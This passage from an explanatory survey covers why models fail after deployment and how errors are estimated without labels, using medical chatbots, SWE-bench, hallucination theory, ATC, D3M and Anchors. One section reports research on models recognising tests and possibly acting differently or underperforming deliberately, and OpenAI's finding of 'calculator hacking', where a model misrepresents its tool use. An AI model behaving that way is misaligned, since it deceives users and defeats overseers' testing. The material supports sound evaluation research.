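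An agent can fail more often on longer tasks even if no single step is harder. Suppose it completes each step correctly 99% of the time, and one mistake ruins the task. It will finish 90% of ten-step tasks (0.99¹⁰) but only 37% of hundred-step tasks (0.99¹⁰⁰). A benchmark of short tasks would show little of this drop.

When a model uses tools or works with people, the result also depends on things outside its training and its test questions, such as what a website returns or what a person does with the answer.

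### Medical advice from a chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports an Oxford-led trial that measured how much difference the user makes. The researchers gave each of 1,298 adults in the UK one or two of ten written medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants listed the conditions they had considered and chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the best action, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

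The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and later repeated the experiment with a language model in place of the human participants.

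| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the best action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Simulated users | 60.7% | 57.3% |

People using a language model were no better than the control group at choosing an action, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, so if a third of the people using models succeeded, nearly half of the control group would have.

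The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of the conversations, about 26 percentage points less often than when they had the whole scenario. Of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, 16 began with an incomplete description. The models also made mistakes of their own. When two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one was correctly told to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

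Accuracy fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the participant's final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were relevant. Of the conditions participants then listed, 39% were relevant, so they were hardly better than chance at picking out the relevant suggestions.

Only the first of these losses fits the usual account of distribution shift, in which the model receives harder inputs than it did in the test. In the second, the model had already made a correct suggestion. The test measured the model's answer but not the patient's decision, which is what matters to the patient.

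Existing tests did not predict how well people did when using the models. Bean and colleagues selected 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing questions. In several cases a model scored above 80% on these questions, while fewer than 20% of people using it succeeded on the matching scenario. Simulated users did better than real ones. Their success at naming conditions in a scenario was unrelated to real users' success, and their success at choosing an action was weakly related.

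The participants were not ill, and the models date from 2024. Newer models would probably score higher when tested alone, but Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether real users would benefit. Users' knowledge may also matter. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised trial from the same year in which AI assistance improved physicians' diagnoses, although physicians with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

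### Code that passes the tests

In programming, too, a benchmark may measure something other than what users need. SWE-bench Verified judges a fix by automatic tests, whereas in a real software project, maintainers read each proposed change and decide whether to accept it. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compared the two standards. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change, and merging it into main means adding it to the project.)

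METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects to review 296 AI-written changes. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They also reviewed human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with 34% approval would score 50%.

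After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 points below the benchmark scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without it, the gap was 35 points. Some rejected changes merely had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, but others did not fix the problem or broke other parts of the program.

The two standards judged the same proposed fixes to the same problems but defined a correct answer differently, as when researchers tested one sepsis model under several definitions of the disease. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* traces part of the mismatch to the origin of such tasks. The original contributors often settled details in long discussions, which the problem description may not include.

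METR assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. OpenAI's audit of the benchmark suggests that this is too strict, since some tests reject correct solutions. METR checked a small sample of failed changes and found a correct solution that the tests had rejected in only one of 27 problems. Correcting for this rate made little difference.

The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage because they had a single attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR does not claim that the models could not write acceptable code. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the size of the gap may differ for current models.

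### Models that recognise a test

Language models are trained on text about AI evaluations, whereas an X-ray classifier may respond to a hospital's markers but has no information about what a test is. Many test prompts also have an obvious format, so a language model can distinguish a test from ordinary use and respond differently. Researchers call the ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness". A model might refuse a harmful request only in tests, or take a harmful action in a simulation because nothing real is at stake. It might also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities.

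In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could distinguish tests from real use. They collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, and asked each model up to five questions about every record, such as whether the conversation served a practical purpose or an assessment. Each record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families had the highest AUC in its family.

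The exact values depend on the choice of records. Every model scored conversations with Claude as more like real use than those with GPT or Gemini models, and which model was in the conversation accounted for 11% of the variation in scores. The records of real use came from public collections, which may not resemble any company's actual traffic.

Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so their study measured what the models can recognise, not whether the models act on it. Evidence on whether models act on it is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which adding remarks about being tested to a model's written reasoning, or removing them, changed how often the model took covert actions. It also cites a 2026 study of open-weight models, whose parameters are public, in which similar changes had at most small effects on the models'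 answers.

These experiments may miss part of the effect, because a model can distinguish tests from use without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found signals of this distinction in the internal activations of all six models it examined, though such signals do not necessarily affect the output. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which aspect of awareness researchers measured.

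Even the possibility that a model recognises a test can make its results hard to interpret. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

### Tests built from real conversations

One response is to test models on what users actually wrote. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this:

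1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with an existing model, without identifying details.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
4. Use another model to count the replies that show each kind of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool.
5. Treat these rates as forecasts, and measure the real rates in the same way after release.

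The simulated conversations looked real by one measure. A detector based on GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 99% to 100% of the records from standard tests. The detector relied largely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. The real conversations it misclassified mostly came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

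Williams and colleagues compared forecasts with results for three releases, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They looked first at misbehaviour whose rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Where both methods applied, the simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. Those prompts also came from real users, but OpenAI had selected them because earlier models responded badly. A test made entirely of real inputs can therefore still misrepresent use if its creators choose unusual ones.

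The forecasts of exact rates were less successful. Williams and colleagues fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates. On the measure they had chosen in advance, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same, but it did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed substantially.

The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

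To find the cause of such errors, the team ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from the period when it was in use. Any remaining difference from the real rates had to come from the simulation, for example from tools that did not work as they do in the real product. The team then compared these results with those from the older conversations to isolate the effect of changes in what users wrote. The simulation caused most of the largest errors. Without its faults, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

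Tools make agents particularly hard to test, because an unreleased model cannot safely act on live systems. Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools' responses in coding sessions by OpenAI staff. A third model was then shown a real session and a simulated one and asked which was real. At first it chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the imitating model more information, including the code as it stood at the time, the figure rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

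OpenAI tested its own method on its own products, and the chat data excluded business customers and conversations with attached files. Outsiders can use public conversations instead, but the forecasts are somewhat less accurate. They were wrong by an average factor of 2.44 with public conversations from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's recent data.

### Does wide training close the gap?

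Some of this evidence suggests that shift matters less for large, widely trained models. Changes in users' messages between two releases caused only modest errors, and even conversations with much older models remained informative. The strongest models that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2024 also did about as well on new arithmetic problems as on familiar ones. A user can also add a missing fact, such as a patient's temperature, to a language model's prompt, whereas a fixed classifier would need retraining to use it.

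These results concern changes in the inputs, but the medical and programming studies found large gaps with other causes. It is unclear whether newer models have narrowed those gaps. In METR's data, maintainers' scores rose more slowly than benchmark scores, by about ten points a year, but the difference was only weakly significant. Among models that had been the best at their release, it was four points a year, with a standard error of 12. Williams and colleagues also warn against assuming that their forecasts would hold after a sudden change in what models can do.

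*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites evidence that evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise tests, grows with model size, and Li and colleagues' results suggest a similar trend across successive commercial models. If this awareness affects behaviour, more capable models could respond well to a wider range of inputs and still be harder to test.

### Errors on familiar questions

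A wrong answer in use is not in itself evidence of distribution shift. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically why language models can make false statements even if every training text is true and users ask about the same things the texts cover.

Their proof connects writing a true statement with recognising one. Imagine a collection in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors. A language model can serve as a classifier for it: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If |V| is the number of valid statements, then

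rate of false statements ≥ 2 × (classification error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities are from those in the training text. Kalai and colleagues argue that it is small after the first stage of training. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is also small, because each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. If the classifier is wrong 10% of the time, nearly 20% of the model's statements will therefore be false.

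Birthdays are hard to classify because they follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one it has not seen. The share of facts that occur only once in a text is a standard estimate of how much is missing from it. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model to be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays after the first stage of training.

Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know", but most benchmarks discourage this by giving one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average. If wrong answers were penalized one point, the same guess would lose 0.4 points on average (0.3 − 0.7), and the model would score higher by abstaining. Developers who choose models by the usual scores may therefore prefer one that guesses,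 although users would be better served by one that admits uncertainty.

Rare failures can also surprise users without any shift. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a chat model that is likely to comply with a harmful request on one prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts has about a 1% chance of including such a prompt, but ten billion prompts in use would include about a hundred.

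Developers can try to predict such failures by scoring how close the model comes to failing on each test prompt and extrapolating from the highest scores. Schwarzer and Niekum tried this with 11 language models on real prompts marked as toxic, scoring each prompt by the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. They split the prompts at random, so the test prompts and the rest came from the same distribution. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all 11 models.

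## Estimating the error rate without labels

A hospital that predicts which patients will die within 14 days must wait two weeks to learn whether today's predictions were right, and by then the staff have acted on them. In the meantime, the hospital has today's inputs, the model's outputs and labelled cases from the source data. Several methods estimate the error rate from these, but each works only if some assumption about the new data is true.

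### Two worlds with the same unlabelled data

In an earlier example, a fifth of the cases in use came from a group C with no examples in the source data, and the model was 77.5% accurate on the rest. Suppose there are two possible labels. If every output for group C is right, overall accuracy is 82%. If the labels in group C are reversed, every output for the group is wrong and overall accuracy is 62%.

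The source data, the unlabelled target inputs and the model's outputs are the same in both worlds, so any method that uses only these gives the same estimate in both. An estimate of 72% would be ten points off in each world, and any other estimate would be further off in one of them. Collecting more unlabelled inputs does not help. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a related result and notes that more unlabelled inputs help determine the mix of inputs, but not the labels that go with them.

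*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves a general limit on estimating accuracy without labels. Unless developers restrict the kind of classifier, they can determine its accuracy on new data only if their assumptions about how the data changed also determine how labels depend on inputs in the new data. Without that restriction, estimating accuracy is as hard as finding the best possible classifier for the new data.

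Even when only a few kinds of shift are possible, unlabeled data may not be enough to determine the error rate. The earlier pneumonia model finds 90% of cases and raises a false alarm on 5% of healthy patients. In winter, 200 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia and the model flags 220. In summer, it flags only 67 of 1,000. If the model responds to a single sign in the X-ray, this drop could have different causes. If pneumonia has become rarer (label shift), the model is less precise than before. If the sign has become rarer but indicates pneumonia as reliably as it did in winter (covariate shift), precision is unchanged.

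| Assumption | Flagged patients who have pneumonia | Precision | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | 18 of 67 | 27% | 5.1% |
| Covariate shift | 55 of 67 | 82% | 3.6% |

Both rows fit the summer data perfectly. According to *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026), the type of shift is generally difficult or impossible to identify from unlabelled data, so developers have to use what they know about the patients to choose between such rows.

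### Reweighting the source errors

Developers who assume covariate shift can estimate the target error from their labelled source examples. They weight each example by q(x)/p(x), the frequency of its input in the target data divided by its frequency in the source data, and take the weighted average of the errors.

In the earlier example with two groups, group A fell from 90% of cases to 50%, so each example from A gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56. Each example from B gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. With error rates of 5% and 30%, the estimate is

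0.9 × 0.56 × 5% + 0.1 × 5 × 30% = 17.5%

This estimate is correct if only the mix of groups has changed. If the labels in group B have changed too, as in the second half of that example, the true error is 22.5% but the estimate is still 17.5%. Reweighting cannot account for group C, because the source data contain no examples of it.

Large weights also make the estimate noisy. A test set of 1,000 examples has only about 100 from group B, and those 100 determine most of the estimate. The estimate's standard deviation is about 2.3 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for the ordinary test score.

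Under label shift, the weights depend on the labels instead, and developers can infer the new label frequencies from the model's outputs. If a share s of the summer patients have pneumonia, the pneumonia model flags 0.9s + 0.05(1 − s) of them. It flags 6.7%, so s is 2%, or 20 patients in 1,000.

### The model's confidence

Nobody can measure how often a particular photograph occurs, so methods for images usually work with a summary of the model's output. Most neural classifiers end with a step called softmax, which converts each class's score z into a share, e^z divided by the sum of e^z over all classes. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 67%, 24% and 9%. The largest share, here 67%, is called the maximum softmax probability, or the model's confidence.

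Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed this number in 2016 as a baseline for detecting misclassified inputs and inputs unlike the training data. A user sets a threshold and distrusts every prediction that scores below it. The method takes little compute and flags individual predictions, but it misses errors the model makes with high confidence.

The average confidence over a batch of inputs can also estimate accuracy. This estimate is right if the model is calibrated, meaning that 80% of the predictions made with 80% confidence are correct, and so on for every other level. Developers can calibrate a model on source data by rescaling its scores, but Garg and colleagues note that such a model is rarely calibrated on data from elsewhere.

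Their own method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), needs a different assumption. Suppose a model is right on eight of ten labelled source examples, and its confidence on the ten is

99, 97, 95, 92, 90, 85, 80, 70, 60 and 55%.

Two outputs were wrong, so the developers choose a threshold that leaves two examples below it, say 65%. They then apply the same threshold to ten unlabelled target examples, with confidence levels of

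98, 93, 88, 81, 75, 72, 64, 58, 52 and 45%.

Four of the ten examples have confidence below the 65% threshold, so ATC estimates an error rate of 40%. Using average confidence instead would give an estimate of 27%. ATC assumes that the number of examples below the threshold matches the number of errors in the target data, as it did in the source data, but those examples don't have to be the ones the model got wrong.

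Garg and colleagues compared ATC with other methods on a range of datasets. The table shows the average distance between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, after calibration on source data. The ATC figures are for a version that uses the spread of the shares over all classes, not just the largest share. In the rows marked "new kinds", the classes are the same, but the pictures show kinds of animal or object absent from training, as if a model had learned "dog" from some breeds and was then tested on others.

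| Target data | Reweighting by confidence | Average confidence | Disagreement of two models | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural changes | 6.5 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images | 4.3 | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Living things, same kinds | 11.1 | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new kinds | 27.0 | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Objects, same kinds | 17.2 | 16.1 | 16.6 | 10.3 |
| Objects, new kinds | 31.5 | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

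ATC was the most accurate in every row, but it was still off by 11 to 18 points on new kinds. An error that large could hide the models' entire drop in accuracy on the rebuilt ImageNet test set.

Garg and colleagues also analysed a simple case in which a model relies on both a genuine feature and a shortcut. If only the strength of the shortcut changes, the ATC estimate approaches the true accuracy as the sample grows. If the genuine feature's values also become less extreme, ATC overestimates accuracy. The result does not cover a model that uses the shortcut alone, such as the earlier X-ray model that looked only at markers. That model could be just as confident at a new hospital, where it was right half the time.

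### Agreement between models

When two models disagree on an input, at least one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 20% of target inputs, their error rates therefore add up to at least 20%, whatever kind of shift has occurred. The total may be higher, because the models can also agree on a wrong answer.

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a regularity that turns agreement into an estimate. Where accuracy on the line holds, the rates at which pairs of neural networks agree on the source and target data lie on almost the same line, which developers can find without target labels:

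1. Collect several networks trained for the same task.
2. For every pair, measure how often the two agree on source inputs and on target inputs.
3. Convert the rates with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal curve, and fit a line with slope a and intercept b.
4. Apply that line to each network's source accuracy: Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b.

For the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set, the agreement line had a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. A network with 95% source accuracy has a Φ⁻¹ value of 1.645. The line maps this to 1.205, which corresponds to a predicted accuracy of 88.6%. The line fitted to the networks' actual accuracies gives 87.9%.

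A refined version, which also uses each network's own agreement with the others, was off by 0.3 to 3.9 points on the datasets where the line fitted well. On the rebuilt ImageNet test set, ATC was off by an average of 1.1 points, compared with 2.1 for the agreement method. On images of tumour tissue and of wildlife, where the line fitted poorly, the agreement method was off by about 5 points and ATC by about 12.

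Developers can check from the unlabelled data whether the agreement rates lie on a line. If they don't, the method is likely to do badly, but a good fit doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate. In the example of the swapped "cat" and "dog" labels, the pictures have not changed, so every pair of networks agrees exactly as often as before. The points would lie on a perfect line and the estimate would equal the source accuracy, even though the networks' answers would now be wrong.

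The match between the two lines also seems to be specific to neural networks. When Baek and colleagues tried random forests (large sets of decision trees) and other older methods, the agreement line had a different slope or intercept from the accuracy line. Developers with only one network can compare versions saved at different times during training. Estimates made this way were off by an average of 2.2 points on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 set and 3.6 on the rebuilt ImageNet set.

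### D3M: an alarm based on disagreement

A hospital may not need an exact error rate if it gets a warning when the model gets worse. Comparing new inputs with old ones is a poor way to produce such warnings, because many changes in the inputs don't reduce the model's accuracy. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, designed a monitor called D3M that should respond only to changes that do. It works in three steps.

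The developers train a neural network whose last layer produces a probability distribution over the scores for each class instead of a single set of scores. The model's output is the class with the highest average probability across this distribution. The developers can draw scores at random from the distribution to generate alternative answers that are plausible given the training data.

The calibration step takes a random batch of held-out source inputs, generates 5,000 alternative sets of answers for it, and records the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the official outputs. Repeating this for 1,000 batches shows how high that rate normally gets.

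In deployment, the monitor calculates the same figure for each batch of new inputs. With a permitted false-alarm rate of 10%, it raises an alarm if the figure reaches the top tenth of those 1,000 values. For example, if the highest disagreement was below 12% in 900 of the source batches, a new batch with 15% would trigger an alarm.

To run the monitor, the hospital needs the network, the 1,000 stored values and the new inputs. It does not need to retrain anything or have access to the training data, which may contain private patient records. Detectron, an earlier monitor that also looks for disagreement, requires both retraining and the training data. At a permitted false-alarm rate of 10%, a hospital that checked one batch a week would get about five false alarms a year even if nothing had changed.

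Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals, with 14-day mortality as the outcome. They first trained a model on older records and applied it to successive half-years from 2018 to 2021. The model's performance barely fell, and D3M raised few alarms. Several methods that compare input distributions raised many alarms for the same periods, according to the project's website.

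To create a harmful change, they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52, of whom 0.8% died, and then mixed in patients over 85, of whom 7.8% died. As the share of older patients grew, the model did worse, and D3M and every other method they tried detected the change more often. D3M's advantage in these records was therefore that it raised fewer false alarms. Because the natural changes did little harm, the study does not show whether D3M would detect a harmful change that arose naturally in a hospital.

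Three public datasets provide detection rates for changes known to reduce accuracy:

| Target data | D3M, batches of 10 | D3M, batches of 50 | D3M, batches of 200 | Detectron, batches of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, other hospitals | 38% | 69% | 99% | 82% |
| Rebuilt CIFAR-10 | 40% | 74% | 99% | 83% |
| Tumour tissue, another hospital | 89% | 99% | 100% | 96% |

D3M was almost always right with 200 inputs but unreliable with small batches. On the heart data, its detection rate with 50 inputs had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points between training runs. The averages also exclude runs with a false-alarm rate of 10% or more on source data. A hospital could apply the same filter, because the filter needs no target data. But Nguyen and colleagues chose the monitor's settings partly by how often D3M detected the deterioration, and a hospital that doesn't know what change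 is coming has no examples of it to tune on. The reported rates are therefore probably somewhat optimistic.

The theory behind D3M assumes covariate shift, so it can miss other kinds of change. If a new treatment meant that similar patients now survived, the inputs and the disagreement rates could stay the same while the model's predictions became less accurate. D3M can also miss problems under covariate shift. Suppose one plausible alternative disagrees with the model on 2% of source inputs and 12% of target inputs, which is a sign of trouble, while another disagrees on 15% of source inputs and 5% of target inputs. The highest rate falls from 15% to 12%, so D3M raises no alarm. More data would not help, because D3M compares only the highest rates. This is less likely when the original model is more accurate, because plausible alternatives can then disagree with it on fewer source inputs.

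Nguyen and colleagues add that the method does not yet work for language models that classify inputs by following a prompt, because it relies on the specially trained last layer.

### Changes in how a model uses its inputs

Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Shift*, monitor the reasons for a model's outputs instead of its inputs or outputs alone. They use feature attributions, which divide each prediction among the inputs. Shapley values, a common version from game theory, add up to the difference between a person's prediction and the average one. For example, if a simple model adds $1,000 to predicted income for every year of education, and the average in the source data is 13 years, education has an attribution of +$3,000 for someone with 16 years. An input that the model ignores always has an attribution of zero.

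The detector is a second classifier. Mougan and colleagues calculate attributions for held-out source examples and for new examples, then train the classifier to tell the two sets apart from the attributions alone. If its AUC on examples it wasn't trained on is close to 0.5, the model is using its inputs much as before. A higher AUC indicates a change, and the classifier's coefficients show which features contributed most to it.

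Mougan and colleagues compared what different kinds of monitoring can detect in artificial data:

| Change | Each input checked separately | Model's outputs | Attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs become correlated | No difference | Difference | Difference |
| An input that the model ignores shifts | Difference | No difference | No difference |
| One input rises and another falls, with the same total | Difference | No difference | Difference |
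| The same inputs get new labels | No difference | No difference | No difference |

In the first case, the model predicted the product of two inputs. With 50,000 examples, statistical tests on each input found nothing unusual, while the same tests on the attributions gave a result very unlikely to be due to chance. In the second case, testing the attributions avoids an unnecessary alarm that testing each input separately raises.

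The advantage was smaller in real data. Mougan and colleagues trained an income model on records of white people, then added growing shares of a group that was absent from training. The detector's AUC had a correlation of 0.98 with the group's share. A simple test of each input did just as well, with a correlation of 0.99.

In another test, they trained an income model on Californian records from 2014 and applied the detector to several states and territories in 2018. California had changed least and Puerto Rico differed most, mainly because of how the model used place of birth. In their study of census data, Liu and colleagues attributed 89% of the accuracy lost between California and Puerto Rico to concept shift. The detector cannot detect concept shift, because attributions depend on the model and its inputs but not on the true labels. If the same holds for these records, the detector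 correctly flagged Puerto Rico, but place of birth may have had little to do with most of the errors.

### Algorithms that can decline to answer

An estimate can be wrong without any sign that it is. In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024) study algorithms that either certify their accuracy on the target data or decline. Such an algorithm receives labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs. It then either rejects the task or accepts it and supplies a classifier, subject to two requirements:

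- If it accepts, the classifier's target error is at most a chosen limit ε, with high probability.
- If the source and target inputs have the same distribution, it accepts, with high probability.

The second requirement rules out an algorithm that always declines. Neither requires any assumption about the target inputs.

The simplest example is a halfspace, a rule that separates two classes by a flat boundary (a straight line in two dimensions). Suppose the boundary passes through the centre of the data. The algorithm uses the labelled source examples to find the boundary's direction to within a small angle. The remaining candidates differ only inside a narrow wedge, so the labels of all inputs outside it are certain. The algorithm then counts the target inputs inside the wedge. If they make up 1% of all target inputs, the error is at most about 1%, but if they make up 30%, the algorithm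 declines. Inputs like those of group C, whose labels the source data don't determine, would count towards the 30%.

For other boundaries and more complicated rules, Klivans and colleagues use an algorithm that compares the averages, variances and higher-order statistics of the two sets of inputs. It gives no result if any of them differ too much.

The certificate does require one rule of the chosen type to be correct for both the source and the target data. If no such rule exists, the guaranteed error grows with β, the combined error of the best joint model. Nobody can calculate β without target labels, so the guarantee is hard to turn into a number. Klivans and colleagues prove that no algorithm of this kind can avoid this dependence on β.

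Their results also cover only simple types of rule, such as halfspaces, decision trees and short logical formulas. The source inputs must follow a particular distribution, usually a standard normal or independent fair coin flips, and hospital records do not look like either. The algorithm certifies only a classifier it has built, so a hospital could not use it to check a model bought elsewhere. It may also decline when a shift is harmless, because the only case in which it must accept is when the inputs have not changed at all.

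For some types of rule, certification is much slower than ordinary learning. Known algorithms can learn convex regions in a time whose exponent grows roughly with √d, where d is the number of inputs, but any algorithm that meets the two requirements above for certification needs an exponent that grows with d.

### Which predictions are wrong, and why

A doctor who learns that 40% of a model's outputs are probably wrong still has to decide which ones to ignore. The ATC threshold doesn't reliably identify them, because Garg and colleagues chose it so that the number of outputs below it would match the number of errors, and correct outputs below the threshold can offset errors above it. The model's confidence applies to a single prediction, but a confidence of 58% gives the doctor no fact about the patient to check and no reasoning to dispute.

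Explanation shift comes closest to giving a reason, because it identifies the features that the model uses differently. Those features distinguish the new data from the old, but the model's outputs may still be correct. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that hospital staff review D3M's alarms and then decide whether to retrain the model or examine it more closely. The alarm identifies only the batch that triggered it, so the staff themselves would have to look for the wrong predictions and what they have in common.

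## Rules that explain predictions and errors

Developers can derive prediction rules from a model alone, without labels. They can learn error rules by searching a model's labelled mistakes for conditions that many of the mistakes share.

### How Anchors derives a prediction rule

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, derive rules by changing parts of an input and checking whether the model's output changes. One of their examples is a model that classifies film reviews and labels "This movie is not bad" as positive. The method works as follows:

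1. Describe the input by features a person can read, such as the words in a sentence, the columns of a table or patches of an image.
2. Start with an empty rule and make a list of candidates, each with one feature of this input as its condition.
3. For each candidate, keep the features in the rule fixed, replace the others at random, and count how often the model's output stays the same.
4. Keep the ten best candidates, add another feature to each, and repeat.
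5. Among the rules that pass a set threshold, choose the one that applies to the most altered inputs.

For the film review, the result is "if the review contains 'not' and 'bad', the output is positive". If x is the original input, z an altered one and f the model, a rule passes when

P(f(z) = f(x) | z satisfies the rule) ≥ 95%

Ribeiro and colleagues call this probability the rule's precision, but it measures agreement with the model, not with the true labels.

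LORE, a method that Guidotti and colleagues proposed in 2018, also generates inputs similar to the one it explains. It fits a small decision tree to the model's outputs on those inputs and takes the rule from the tree. Other branches of the tree show which changes to the input would have led to a different output.

### Finding a shortcut by reading the rule

The earlier model that diagnosed pneumonia from a marker on the X-ray is an example. If the method keeps a shadow in the lung and replaces the rest of the image, the model's output changes in many trials. If it keeps only the marker, the output stays "pneumonia" every time, so the method produces the rule "if there is a marker, the output is pneumonia". Even without knowing whether this patient is ill, a radiologist can see that the marker should not decide the diagnosis.

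Ribeiro and colleagues found similar cases in real models. One model answered questions about pictures. When asked what animal was shown in a picture of a dog, it correctly answered "dog". The rule for this answer contained only the word "What", and the model also answered "dog" when asked what floor was featured. Another model predicted whether released prisoners would be arrested again. One of its rules predicted re-arrest for unmarried black men with one to five earlier offences whose crime was not against property. Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that the model would be unfair if courts used it for bail decisions.

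They then tested whether rules help people predict a model's behaviour. They asked 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course to predict a model's outputs for new inputs, and allowed them to answer "I don't know". Some students saw rules and others saw explanations from LIME, an older method that gives each feature a positive or negative weight. The table shows how often the students' predictions were right, excluding "I don't know" answers.

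| Task | No explanation | One LIME explanation | One rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 55% | 68% | 100% |
| Re-arrest | 83% | 98% | 98% |
| Questions about a first picture | 62% | 58% | 93% |
| Questions about a second picture | 68% | 76% | 99% |

The students with rules were more accurate partly because they answered less often. In the income task they made predictions for 43% of the cases, compared with 89% for those with LIME. After a second explanation, their advantage in accuracy disappeared on income (87% against 90% with LIME), but they were well ahead on re-arrest (96% against 73%). The study shows that people can use a rule to learn when the model will give a certain output, but it did not test whether they can find errors.

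A single rule also covers little of what a model does. In simulations on three tabular datasets, the average rule applied to 1% to 29% of new cases, depending on the data and the model. Ten well-chosen rules covered about half of the re-arrest cases for one of the models. For a prediction the model was barely confident in, the rule needed nine conditions, so it applied to few other people. *How do I fool you?* (2019) notes that explanations of single predictions are useful to someone who plans to review every decision. A developer who wants to know where a model fails would have to read many such explanations.

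### Do explanations reveal unknown shortcuts?

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested whether people can find shortcuts with three other kinds of explanation. They trained models to rely on shortcuts they had chosen, so they knew what a good explanation should reveal.

The researchers used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs. To the training images of one class, they added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They classified a model as relying on one of these signals if adding it to other images switched more than 85% of the outputs to that class. They classified a model as normal if no signal switched more than 10%.

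The researchers tested three kinds of explanation. Feature attributions, drawn as maps, show which pixels mattered most to an output. TCAV, a concept method, measures how much an output depends on a concept that the user names, such as "tag". The third kind ranks training images by their influence on an output.

For images with the tag, Adebayo and colleagues measured how closely each map resembled an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A score of 1 means the two maps are identical. The ranges cover four attribution methods.

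| Images | Model that relies on the tag | Model that ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Hands | 0.65–0.81 | 0.46–0.61 |
| Knees | 0.47–0.76 | 0.41–0.63 |
| Dogs | 0.71–0.88 | 0.73–0.81 |

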